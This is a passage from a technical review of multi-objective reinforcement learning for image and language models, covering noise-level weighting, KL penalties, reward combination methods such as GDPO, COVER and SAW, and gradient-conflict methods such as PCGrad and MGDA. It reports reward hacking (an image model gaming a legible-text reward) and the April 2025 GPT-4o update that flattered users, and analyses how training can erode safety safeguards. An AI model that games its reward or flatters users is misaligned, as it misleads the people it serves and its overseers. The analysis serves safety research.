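Adding AdaScope to DDPO, an established reinforcement learning method, cut the time per batch from 4.55 to 2.65 minutes and the time to reach a score of 22 on PickScore, a model of human preferences, from 13.2 to 5.4 hours. These figures imply that training took about 122 batches instead of 174, so each batch was also more effective. The images became more varied at the same PickScore. Results for other methods were less uniform. Adding AdaScope to D3PO when training on an aesthetic score saved time but lowered a separate preference score from 0.89 to 0.76.

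A later method from an overlapping team gives the skipped steps a different reward instead of leaving them out. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) reward movement away from the initial noise in the noisiest steps, use the preference reward only in the middle steps, and encourage stable convergence in the final ones. The first reward doesn't depend on the prompt, so it can't teach the model what to depict.

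### KL penalties and reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score while its outputs get worse. For example, in *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) rewarded an image model for writing legible text, and it produced the text in noisy images with blurred backgrounds.

Reinforcement learning can include a KL penalty for each denoising step. A penalty calculated from the step's own Gaussian distributions already includes the exact weight ω_t, and the same β applies at every noise level. But as the trained model improves, it moves further from a fixed reference model, and the penalty can grow until it slows learning.

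GARDO applies the penalty only to images whose reward looks suspicious. It measures an image's uncertainty as its rank within the batch on the training reward minus its average rank on two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch for legible text, but only 20% and 30% on the other two scores, has an uncertainty of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. GARDO reports that penalising about the most uncertain 10% of images was enough to prevent reward hacking. It also updates the reference model during training.

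In this design, β varies from image to image and is zero for most of them. The design's protection depends on the two extra reward models detecting what the first one misses.

### Which rewards favour which noise levels

Ma and colleagues studied noise-level weights directly. Their training method generates images, scores them and calculates GRPO advantages. It then adds fresh noise to the finished images and uses the change in the model's denoising loss as a stand-in for the change in log-probability. They weighted the velocity error by

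$$w_\alpha(s)\propto(1-s)^{2(1-\alpha)}$$

A single number, α, therefore sets how strongly training concentrates on high noise.

| α | Equivalent loss | Weight in the noisier half | Weight in the noisiest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Velocity | 50% | 10% |
| 0 | Clean image | 88% | 27% |
| −1 | None of the three | 97% | 41% |
| −3 | None of the three | 99.8% | 61% |

The image runs all started from the same model, which generates 32-pixel images like those in CIFAR-10, and used up to 800 updates, three random seeds and no KL penalty. Before each run, the loss was rescaled so that all weightings began at the same overall size. This prevented a weighting from doing better just because its loss started larger, a possibility that many comparisons of token weights don't rule out.

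| Reward | What it favours | Best α of seven from −1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-A35 | A car with red in a set region | −1 |
| Mixed | A car with fine red detail in a set region | −1 |
| CLIP | A car, as judged by one image network | −1 |
| SimCLR | A car, as judged by another network | −1 |
| Digit7 | A handwritten seven, which CIFAR-10 doesn't contain | −0.5 |
| Edge | Edges with the statistics of real photographs | 0 |

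The four rewards for cars were highest at the setting that put the most weight on high noise among those first tested, which fits the earlier finding that a model settles an image's subject at high noise. When Ma and colleagues tried lower values of α, CLIP and Mixed did best at α = −3. The weighting made a large difference to the average peak reward. For CLIP, this was 0.39 with the clean-image weighting and 0.86 at α = −3. For Digit7, it was 0.65 with the clean-image weighting and 0.31 with the velocity weighting.

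Halving or doubling the overall loss left the best α unchanged for four of the six rewards. For Mixed, keeping the α chosen at the standard loss size lowered the reward by up to 0.13. A team can therefore choose the shape of the weighting before its size, but should recheck the shape afterwards.

The robot tasks used policies that learned from scratch. In three simulated tasks, Acrobot, Walker and Cartpole, the policies did best with more weight at high noise than their usual loss gives. For the four-legged robot Spot, the usual loss did best. Ma and colleagues also tried text-to-image models, where the best α again differed between rewards, but they ran each setting only once.

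Ma and colleagues score images generated from a fixed set of starting noise, using the same reward they train on. A weighting that helps a model exploit flaws in that reward would therefore also score well. Their results show how to raise a reward quickly, but a team that uses them needs a separate check that the images are still good.

Their results also seem to conflict with AdaScope, which skips the noisiest steps, but a difference in training methods may explain this. AdaScope's gradient depends on the random choices the model made at each step, and early choices are weakly linked to the final reward. The method of Ma and colleagues adds noise to a finished image, so the model has a definite target image even at the noisiest level. Image size and model type also differ, so resolving the conflict would require comparing both methods on one model.

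### Gradient agreement and the behavioural gap

A short calculation shows why the best weighting could depend on the model as well as the reward. Take the ideal model from the KL-constrained objective and add noise to its images. When the reward is weak relative to β, the ratio between its distribution of noisy images and the current model's is approximately

$$\log\frac{p_R(x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_t)}\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid x_t]-\mathbb{E}[R]\Big)$$

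The correction needed at x_t follows the slope of this quantity, so it is large where a small change in the noisy image substantially changes the current model's expected reward.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a car and 0 for anything else. At a noise level where the image could still become a car or a boat, a small change can greatly affect the expected reward. Once the car is visible, the expected reward stays near 1 and there is little left to correct. For the same reason, a language model gets no gradient on average once its earlier tokens have determined whether an answer is harmful. A model that never draws cars can't be shifted towards them at high noise and has to learn their shapes instead.

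Ma and colleagues call the difference between current and rewarded behaviour the behavioural gap. They hypothesise that the best weighting depends on this gap and changes as training closes it.

The evidence comes from comparing gradients between noise levels. Each comparison used a separate batch for each gradient, because computing both from the same images makes them look more alike than they are. When the image model refined something it could already draw, only a few noise levels had similar gradients. When the walking robot Go2 learned from scratch, gradients broadly agreed across noise levels under the better weighting, but those at high and low noise opposed each other under the worse one. The results for Digit7 fell between those for the image model and Go2.

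Agreement between gradients is not a reliable sign of progress, though. In two image runs, the reward fell while the gradients grew larger and more alike, and in another it fell as their agreement weakened.

The hypothesis is plausible but not well tested. Ma and colleagues never measured the gap, and with six rewards it is hard to separate the gap's effect from that of the kind of feature each reward favours. They also found no significant relationship between a reward's initial sensitivity to small image changes and the benefit of high-noise weights. A more direct test would use one reward to train several models that initially satisfy it to different degrees.

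### Changing the weights during training

If the gap matters, a fixed weighting should perform worse than one that changes during training. Ma and colleagues began image runs with most of the weight at high noise, then raised α over 100 or 200 updates.

| Reward | Best fixed α | Peak reward | Schedule | Peak reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | −3 | 0.908 | −3 to −0.5 | 0.987 |
| CLIP | −3 | 0.865 | −3 to 0 | 0.911 |
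| Digit7 | 0 | 0.654 | −2 to 1 | 0.690 |

On Digit7, the velocity weighting (α = 1) was poor from the start of training but useful after 400 updates. The schedule's endpoints also matter, since a schedule from −2 to 0 reached only 0.642. Ma and colleagues designed the schedules after seeing earlier learning curves, so a new reward would need its own schedule search.

For the robots, weight moved in the opposite direction, towards high noise. The average peak return was 208 on Acrobot and 780 on Walker, compared with 193 and 760 for the best fixed weighting. However, separate batches of runs with a fixed weighting reached 214 and 816, so these gains could be due to chance.

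Two ways of choosing weights with less compute had mixed results. The first started runs with four values of α and dropped the weaker half after 200 updates and again after 400, using as much training as two full runs. It matched or beat the usual losses on the four image rewards tested, but in a replay of the robot runs, an early cut discarded Spot's best weighting and lowered the selected return from 314 to 233. The second recalculated the whole weighting every 20 updates from recent gradients. The reward deteriorated in all 33 runs, and they stopped early.

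### What this means for content safeguards

The results above don't show whether a model trained to avoid violent or sexual images still avoids them after preference training. They are preference scores, quality measures and task rewards, and Yang and colleagues deliberately kept sensitive content out of the prompts for their human evaluation.

A weighting with α = −1 puts 97% of its weight in the noisier half of the range, where a safeguard against depicting a subject has to act. If the run has no KL penalty and no safety prompts, nothing in the loss protects the safeguard there. A weighting that favours low noise is less likely to change the subject of an image, though it still could, because all noise levels share the same parameters.

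Updating the reference model adds another risk. Kang and colleagues limit how far the reference may move, but they measure the distance on preferred images from the training data. If no prompt in that data triggers the safeguard, the reference can lose it while the measured distance stays small. The KL constraint then keeps the trained model close to a reference that no longer refuses to depict the subject. GARDO's selective penalty has a similar gap, because a harmful image that gets high scores from all three reward models has low uncertainty and is not penalised.

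A team can check for such damage at each noise level. It can generate images with the trained model from prompts that should trigger the safeguard, and record ω_t‖ε_θ − ε_ref‖² at every step, using the original safety-trained model as the reference. The terms show where the two models differ, and their sum is the KL divergence over the path in nats. If harmful images have become more common, the team can rerun the prompts with the trained model at high noise and the original model at low noise, then swap the two models. If harmful images appear only when the trained model is used at high noise, the damage is at high noise, and the next run needs safety prompts or a stronger KL penalty there.

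## Combining several rewards into one score

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit this behaviour. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

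OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) attributes a model update's sycophancy partly to reward weighting. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with the update's other changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

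OpenAI calls this diagnosis an early assessment and writes only that each change "may have played a part". The post gives no weights and no results from a training run without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the weighting.

The tests before release mostly looked good. The small group of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model, but those tests used thumbs ratings as one of their measures, so they were not an independent check on the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the model because of the positive user results.

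OpenAI also tests many changes separately before combining them, which can miss a problem that appears only when the changes are combined. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.6 points. The candid answer still leads by 0.4 points with either new signal alone, but trails by 0.2 points with both. If β is 0.1, the optimal model's odds of giving the candid answer rather than the flattering one are 55 times the reference model's odds with one new signal, and about a seventh of those odds with both.

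### Why written weights differ from effective ones

The usual way to combine rewards is linear scalarisation, which adds them up with a weight on each:

$$s=\sum_k w_k\,r_k$$

GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average, so a reward that gives every answer to a prompt the same value cancels out, whatever its weight. More generally, if the score is the weighted sum s = Σ_k w_k r_k, reward k's share of the variance in s is w_k Cov(r_k, s)/Var(s), and these shares add up to 1.

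Suppose a correctness reward has a standard deviation of 2 within a group, a format reward has one of 0.3, and the two are uncorrelated. With equal weights, correctness supplies 98% of the variation in the combined score. The format reward would need a weight 6.7 times as large to contribute equally. In a three-reward example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), the reward with the largest scale accounts for 91.1% of the variation.

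A safety reward that almost every answer earns also contributes little to the variance of the combined score. If 99% of answers earn a safety reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, its variance is 0.0099. A helpfulness reward of 1 that half the answers earn has a variance of 0.25. If the two rewards are uncorrelated and have equal weights, safety contributes about 4% of the combined score's variance.

### Normalising each reward separately

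GRPO gives answers with the same total score the same advantage. For example, a helpful but unsafe answer and a safe but unhelpful one can both score 1. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that even with continuous rewards, if the other answers in the group stay fixed, an answer's rewards affect its advantage only through their sum.

Normalisation also removes information about how far apart the answers' total scores are. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the answers score 0 and 1 in total, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If they score 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, even though the better answer now satisfies both rewards instead of one.

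GDPO, which Liu and colleagues released in January 2026, normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

It then normalises the results over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the advantages larger. Before this step, two answers that differ on one reward get ±0.71, and two that differ on both get ±1.41. The table shows a group of four answers with equal weights.

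| Answer | Helpful | Safe | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.37 |
| D | 1 | 1 | +1.50 | +1.37 |

GDPO penalises the unsafe answer A more than the unhelpful answers B and C, because unsafe answers are rarer in this group.

GDPO doesn't separate every combination of rewards. If three answers score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, each totals 1. With equal weights, the two sets of normalised values cancel exactly, so all three answers get an advantage of zero, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives them non-zero advantages.

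*MO-GRPO* (2025) had already proposed a separate advantage for each reward. It shows that if K rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the combined advantage, so all have equal influence. With four rewards, each correlation is 0.5. In TRL, a common training library, the setting for GDPO is `multi_objective_aggregation="normalize_then_sum"`, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

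### How well GDPO works

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, mathematics and coding. In the mathematics runs, the model received rewards for correct results and for answers of at most 4,000 tokens.

| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
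| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Answers over the limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Answers over the limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |

Over three models and five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons and had higher accuracy in 10. On AIME, training with either method lowered all three models' accuracy, but GDPO lowered it less. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO was not a substitute for GDPO, since that version's rate of correct format in the tool-calling runs was 0%.

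Results from other teams are mixed. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image model on a preference reward and a reward for following the prompt faithfully. Training on either one alone made the other worse, while GDPO improved both. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four failed attempts with variants of GDPO and concludes that separate normalisation diluted the correctness signal among less important rewards. Two of those runs also had technical failures, so they are weaker evidence about the method.

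Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models a learned reward as true quality plus random error. If, across the answers to a prompt, true quality has a variance of 0.01 and the error 0.04, noise makes up 80% of the normalised reward's variance, yet the division gives that reward the same spread as an accurate one. In that paper's GRPO experiments with a learned reward, removing the division improved both quality and variety. GDPO applies the division to every reward separately, so a noisy reward with little real variation can gain influence.

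Even after normalisation, changing a reward's weight may have little effect. Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, and the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit. Length was much easier to learn than correctness, and the model met the length limit first almost regardless of the weight.

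Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. When a short answer earned the length reward only if it was correct, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on the conditional length reward then steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as intended.

### When good performance outweighs a violation

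When rewards are added into one score, a high value on one can make up for a low value on another. Suppose an answer has normalised values of +1 on each of three quality rewards and −2 on safety. With equal weights, its advantage is +1, so training makes this unsafe answer more likely. With a larger safety weight, the quality rewards must be higher to outweigh the low safety value, but they can still do so.

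Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, where they trained a model to talk with simulated dementia patients. Serious safety violations occurred in 11.5% of test conversations after training with GRPO and 7.6% after training with GDPO. When they took safety out of the sum and gave every violating conversation a fixed negative advantage, the rate fell to 2.8%, while the score for quality of care fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72.

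### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a condition for whether training on a combined score improves a particular reward. They treat a training step as a small version of the KL-constrained problem, with the current model p as the reference and a step size η in place of 1/β. The updated model is then

$$p^+(y)\;\propto\;p(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,s(y)\big)$$

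For a small η, exp(ηs) is approximately 1 + ηs. Dividing by the total so that the probabilities sum to one gives

$$p^+(y)\approx p(y)\,\big[1+\eta\,(s(y)-\mathbb{E}[s])\big]$$

Multiplying both sides by a reward r_m and adding up over all answers gives the change in its average:

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[r_m]\approx\eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r_m s]-\mathbb{E}[r_m]\,\mathbb{E}[s]\big)=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)$$

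To first order, a reward therefore rises only if answers that score well on it also tend to have a high combined score. The covariance is taken over answers to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. For a weighted sum it splits into

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)=\sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,r_j)$$

Suppose helpfulness has a variance of 1, safety has a variance of 0.04, and their covariance is −0.1. With weights of 0.5 each, the covariance of safety with the score is 0.5 × 0.04 − 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.03. Training lowers safety although its weight is positive and equal to that of helpfulness. If safety has weight w and helpfulness has 1 − w, safety rises only when

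$$0.04\,w-0.1\,(1-w)>0$$

This requires w to be above 71%. Helpfulness also rises as long as w is below 91%, so both improve between those two values.

GDPO's normalisation would help here. It gives both rewards a variance of 1, so their covariance equals their correlation, which is −0.5. With equal weights, safety's covariance with the score is then 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25. This covariance is positive for any two equally weighted rewards with a correlation above −1, but it can be negative with three rewards. For example, if safety has a correlation of −0.6 with each of two helpfulness rewards, its covariance with the sum of all three rewards, before weighting, is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2.

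The law also explains why a decline can be hard to notice at first. When a model gives either a candid or a flattering answer and flattery scores slightly higher, candour falls at each step by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of flattery. This product is 0.0099 at p = 1% and 0.25 at p = 50%, so the decline is about 25 times faster at 50%. If each step adds 0.1 to the log-odds of flattery, the model takes 46 steps to go from 1% to 50% and another 46 to reach 99%.

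### Testing the law

Lu and Jiang trained models on mathematics problems with equal weights on accuracy, clarity and conciseness. An answer counted as concise if it was shorter than the average of all training answers so far, so the standard got stricter as answers got shorter. When they rewarded accuracy alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached a final accuracy of 0.54 with answers averaging 505 tokens. When they rewarded all three, its final accuracy was 0.36 and its answers averaged 113 tokens.

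One study tested ten ways of setting the weights on three small models. In 19 of the 30 runs, accuracy fell well below its peak while another objective improved. This happened both with methods that combine rewards and with methods that combine gradients. Of the 19 runs, 18 used the two Qwen2.5 models. With the newer Qwen3-1.7B, most methods improved all three objectives together.

The covariance predicted some of these declines but not the most important one. In a test of instruction following, the helpfulness reward, which only counted words, had a negative covariance with the score on 42% of prompts, and that reward fell. On the mathematics problems, the covariance for accuracy was almost never negative, yet accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.36.

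Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the law covering only a single step. That can't be the whole explanation, because a reward that rises at every step can't fall overall. The derivation also assumes that the model can change each answer's probability freely, but real updates change parameters that all prompts share. Real updates also aren't infinitely small, and accuracy on new problems can fall while accuracy on training problems rises. So a negative covariance is a useful warning, but a positive one is only weak evidence that the reward will rise.

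### Raising a weight when the covariance is low

COVER, the method that Lu and Jiang propose, tracks a running average c̄ of each reward's covariance with the advantage. If the average is below a target c*, COVER raises that reward's weight:

$$\log w_m\;\leftarrow\;\log w_m+\eta_w\,\max(0,\;c^*-\bar c_m)$$

where η_w sets the speed. A weight never falls, though its share of the total can. The calculation needs only the rewards and advantages that training already produces. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics.

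| Target for accuracy | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 189 |

COVER helped only when the target covariance was 0.20 or more. The covariance never reached those targets, so COVER raised the weight at every step, much as a fixed schedule would. A run with a preset increase to 74% would show whether the feedback matters. On a coding task, COVER reduced the drop in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090 while raising the pass rate's share of the weight from 50% to 63%.

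Other results were weaker. With GRPO, COVER did about as well as equal weights on all three small models. On a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell more on average with a target of 0.40 than with equal weights. On a summarisation task, summaries shrank to about four tokens with or without COVER. Lu and Jiang accept that COVER can slow a gradual decline but can't reverse a collapse.

The safety data provide no evidence about safeguards. The harmlessness reward came from a toxic-language classifier and was already 0.999 out of 1 before training. COVER still raised this reward's weight at every step, to 71% of the total, because a reward that hardly varies always has a low covariance.

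### Lowering the weight of mastered rewards

SAW responds to a mastered reward in the opposite way. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, observe that models learn some rewards much sooner than others, and argue that the remaining variation in a mastered reward is mostly noise. They measure each reward's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean, over each batch. Its weight is its share of the total:

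$$w_k=\frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_j \mathrm{CV}_j}$$

Suppose four answers score 0.94, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.97 on a mastered reward, and 0.04, 0, 0 and 0 on a new one. With equal weights, GRPO gives the first answer an advantage of 0 and the second +1.63, so noise in the old reward hides the only progress on the new one. SAW weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, which is 0.02 for the old reward and 1.73 for the new one. The new reward therefore gets 99% of the weight, and the first answer gets the highest combined score.

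GDPO can fail in a similar way because it scales up small fluctuations until they are as large as a real difference. With GDPO, SAW applies its weights to the normalised advantages instead of the raw rewards.

The gains were modest. With GRPO, SAW raised tool-calling accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.3% to 36.4% on a 3-billion-parameter one. With GDPO, it raised accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% on the smaller model and from 35.6% to 36.6% on the larger. Without SAW, GDPO did worse than GRPO on the larger model, which did not happen in Liu and colleagues' experiments. SAW added less than 3% to training time, while a method that set weights from gradients added about 160% to 190%. The SAW experiments tested only two rewards at a time, and neither task had a safety reward.

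SAW's rule is risky for safeguards because it puts less weight on safety as unsafe answers become rare. If 99% of answers earn a safety reward of 1 and half earn a helpfulness reward, safety gets 9% of the weight. If 99.9% are safe, it gets 3%. The remaining failures may be real violations rather than noise, and the rule reduces the pressure to correct them. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) also reduces the weight of mastered objectives, so it needs the same caution. Both methods would be safer with a minimum weight on safety.

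### Conflict inside the reward model

Many developers train one reward model on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so the proportions of each in the data determine the balance between them before the developers choose any weights. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied how this affects the scores by training 54 small reward models, a third on helpfulness data, a third on harmlessness data and a third on both.

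They then took the test cases that at least one of the two specialised models judged correctly and measured the share that the mixed model also judged correctly. The share was 62% on harmlessness tests and 57% on helpfulness tests. It was 87% for refusing offensive requests but only 43% for refusing dangerous ones. These figures exaggerate the conflict, because a specialised model can be right by luck. If all three models guessed at random between two answers, the share would be 50%.

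Even when the mixed models ranked answers correctly, their scores were closer to zero. In training that uses raw scores, smaller differences between scores act like a larger β. GRPO's normalisation would restore the size of these differences, but would also magnify any errors in the scores.

Tanwar and Atanasova also found that nearly half of the neurons most active on helpfulness or harmlessness data were the same for both. When they copied these shared neurons' activity into a mixed model, activity from a helpful model and activity from a harmless model pushed its judgements in opposite directions. The models in both families were small, and larger reward models may have more capacity to represent the objectives separately.

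Separate reward models avoid this interference, but they may not measure the qualities they are named for. In one test, models trained only on harmlessness scored a proper answer above a refusal 6% of the time when the question sounded dangerous but was harmless. When the question did call for a refusal, they scored the refusal higher 99% of the time. A larger weight on such a reward would mainly train a model to refuse more often.

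### Conflict that comes from the prompts

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that the prompts limit which combinations of rewards a model can reach, so weighting doesn't address the underlying cause. They sampled up to 64 answers to each prompt in a safety dataset. More than 30% of the answers got the lowest score for helpfulness, and increasing the number of samples from 16 to 64 didn't raise the best scores.

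Huang and colleagues' method, MORA, selects prompts on which the model scores poorly for one objective and has a language model merge each with a request that serves another objective. It keeps a merged prompt only if some of the model's answers meet the requirements and others don't. It then uses DPO to train the model on the best acceptable answer and the worst unacceptable one. They report an average gain of 4.6% when they trained on all objectives together, and gains of 5% to 12.4% on single objectives when they trained on the objectives one after another.

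All the sampled answers came from one model, and a better model might write safer and more useful ones, so the sampling results don't prove that the prompts are the limit. The order of training also had a large effect on helpfulness. With ordinary DPO and 16 samples per prompt, training on safety and helpfulness together gave a harmless rate of 99.5% and a helpfulness win rate of 54.4%, while training on them one after the other gave 99.8% and 39.6%.

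The covariance law fits this account well because it averages over prompts. For a purely dangerous request, a more helpful answer is usually less safe, so the covariance between helpfulness and safety is negative. For a merged request, the model can refuse the dangerous part and help with the rest, so one answer can score well on both. In the earlier example, safety fell at equal weights because its covariance with helpfulness was −0.1. If merged prompts raised the average covariance above −0.04, safety would rise at the same weights.

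## Resolving conflicts between the gradients of different objectives

Training on a sum of rewards follows a single gradient, which can raise the total while making one objective worse. Other methods compute a separate gradient for each objective at every step and try to combine them into an update that improves every objective. Most of these methods come from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once.

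Let g_i be the direction in parameter space that improves objective i fastest. A small step along d improves that objective by about g_i · d times the learning rate.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the improvement directions are (1, 0) for helpfulness and (−0.6, 0.3) for safety. Their dot product is negative (−0.6), so they conflict. Their plain sum, (0.4, 0.3), improves helpfulness by 0.40 but changes safety by −0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = −0.15. A weighted sum improves both only if helpfulness has between 37.5% and 42.9% of the weight, and this range moves as the gradients change during training.

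### How each method sets the weights

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them up. If g_i · g_j is negative, PCGrad replaces g_i with

$$g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j$$

In the example, PCGrad changes the helpfulness direction to (0.2, 0.4) and the safety direction to (0, 0.3). Their sum, (0.2, 0.7), improves helpfulness by 0.20 and safety by 0.09. With two objectives, PCGrad never harms either to first order, because each corrected gradient is perpendicular to the other objective's original gradient. With three or more, removing one conflict can bring back another.

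The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_i\alpha_i\,g_i\Big\|^2\qquad\text{with }\alpha_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

Here the weights are 0.40 on helpfulness and 0.60 on safety, and the step is (0.03, 0.18), a quarter as long as PCGrad's. The step improves both objectives by 0.03. The improvements are equal because, if one were larger, moving weight to the other objective would make the average shorter.

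GradNorm (2018) adjusts the loss weights until the weighted gradients have similar lengths, with a higher target for objectives that are learning slowly. Nash-MTL (2022) models the update as a bargaining problem and maximises the product of the objectives' improvements for a step of limited length. With two objectives, this gives the same direction as scaling the gradients to equal length and adding them. FAMO (2023) tracks the percentage by which each loss falls and raises the weight of the one falling most slowly, which avoids calculating a separate gradient for each objective.

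CAGrad stays closer to the ordinary average gradient, g₀. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, search within a limited distance of g₀ for the step that most improves the worst-off objective:

$$\max_d\;\min_i\; g_i\cdot d\qquad\text{with }\|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|$$

Setting c to 0 gives plain averaging, and a very large c gives the direction of MGDA. In the example, c = 0.5 is just enough to improve both objectives, while c = 0.4 still makes safety slightly worse.

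| Method | Step | Change in helpfulness | Change in safety | Helpfulness's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0.40, 0.30) | +0.40 | −0.15 | 50% |
| PCGrad | (0.20, 0.70) | +0.20 | +0.09 | 41% |
| MGDA | (0.03, 0.18) | +0.03 | +0.03 | 40% |
| Gradients of equal length | (0.11, 0.45) | +0.11 | +0.07 | 40% |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.09, 0.21) | +0.09 | +0.01 | 42% |

The last column gives the weights that would make a plain weighted sum point in the same direction. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad always amounts to rescaling the losses at each step. In the example, PCGrad multiplies the helpfulness gradient by 1.6 and the safety gradient by 2.3.

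The methods also differ in where they can stop. With c below 1, CAGrad can stop only where the gradient of the average loss is zero. MGDA can stop at any point where no step improves every objective, such as one where two gradients point in opposite directions. Kurin and colleagues note that Nash-MTL can stop at the same points. With MGDA and Nash-MTL, the final balance between objectives can therefore depend on the starting model instead of on a deliberate choice.

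### What happens to the developer's weights

When two objectives conflict, MGDA improves both by the same amount, Nash-MTL improves each in proportion to the length of its gradient, and PCGrad improves each in proportion to the square of that length. These rules can override the weights a developer set.

Suppose the developer multiplies the helpfulness loss by 4 before applying each method.

| Method | Effect of multiplying the helpfulness loss by 4 |
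|---|---|
| Plain sum | Helpfulness rises faster and safety falls faster |
| PCGrad | Helpfulness gains four times as much relative to safety, but neither falls |
| Nash-MTL | The direction does not change |
| MGDA | Helpfulness improves only a quarter as fast as safety |

With MGDA, giving an objective a larger weight reduces its improvement relative to the others. The method equalises the improvements in the weighted losses, so a loss with a larger multiplier needs less real improvement to match the rest. A team that multiplies its safety loss by 4 to protect a safeguard would therefore get less safety improvement relative to helpfulness. Many implementations also rescale the gradients first, which changes the priorities again.

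A safeguard the model has already learned causes a different problem. If its gradient is a tenth as long as the helpfulness gradient and at right angles to it, MGDA puts 99% of the weight on safety. If the model refuses in every GRPO sample on every safety prompt, and the run has no KL penalty, the safety gradient is zero. The shortest weighted average of the gradients is then zero too, so MGDA makes no update. PCGrad has the opposite weakness. A zero gradient conflicts with nothing, so PCGrad leaves updates from other data unchanged, even if they gradually weaken the refusals.

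### The case for a plain weighted sum

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate English into two languages and varied the weights by changing the share of examples in each. For French and Chinese, the results traced a Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where no model can improve on one objective without getting worse on the other. Models trained with MGDA, GradNorm, PCGrad and two similar methods all fell on this front, so a suitable sampling rate could have replaced any of these methods. In most runs, the weights they chose hardly changed during training.

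With French and Romanian, the weighted sum did better than the specialised methods. Romanian had 610,000 training examples and French had 41 million. Sampling the two languages at roughly 30% and 70% produced models that beat all the others on both languages in testing. The specialised methods produced nearly equal weights and generalised worse.

Computing a separate gradient for each objective also slowed training in these experiments, from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin and colleagues spent the same compute on a network with four times as many layers, trained with a plain weighted sum of the losses, and this improved the whole Pareto front.

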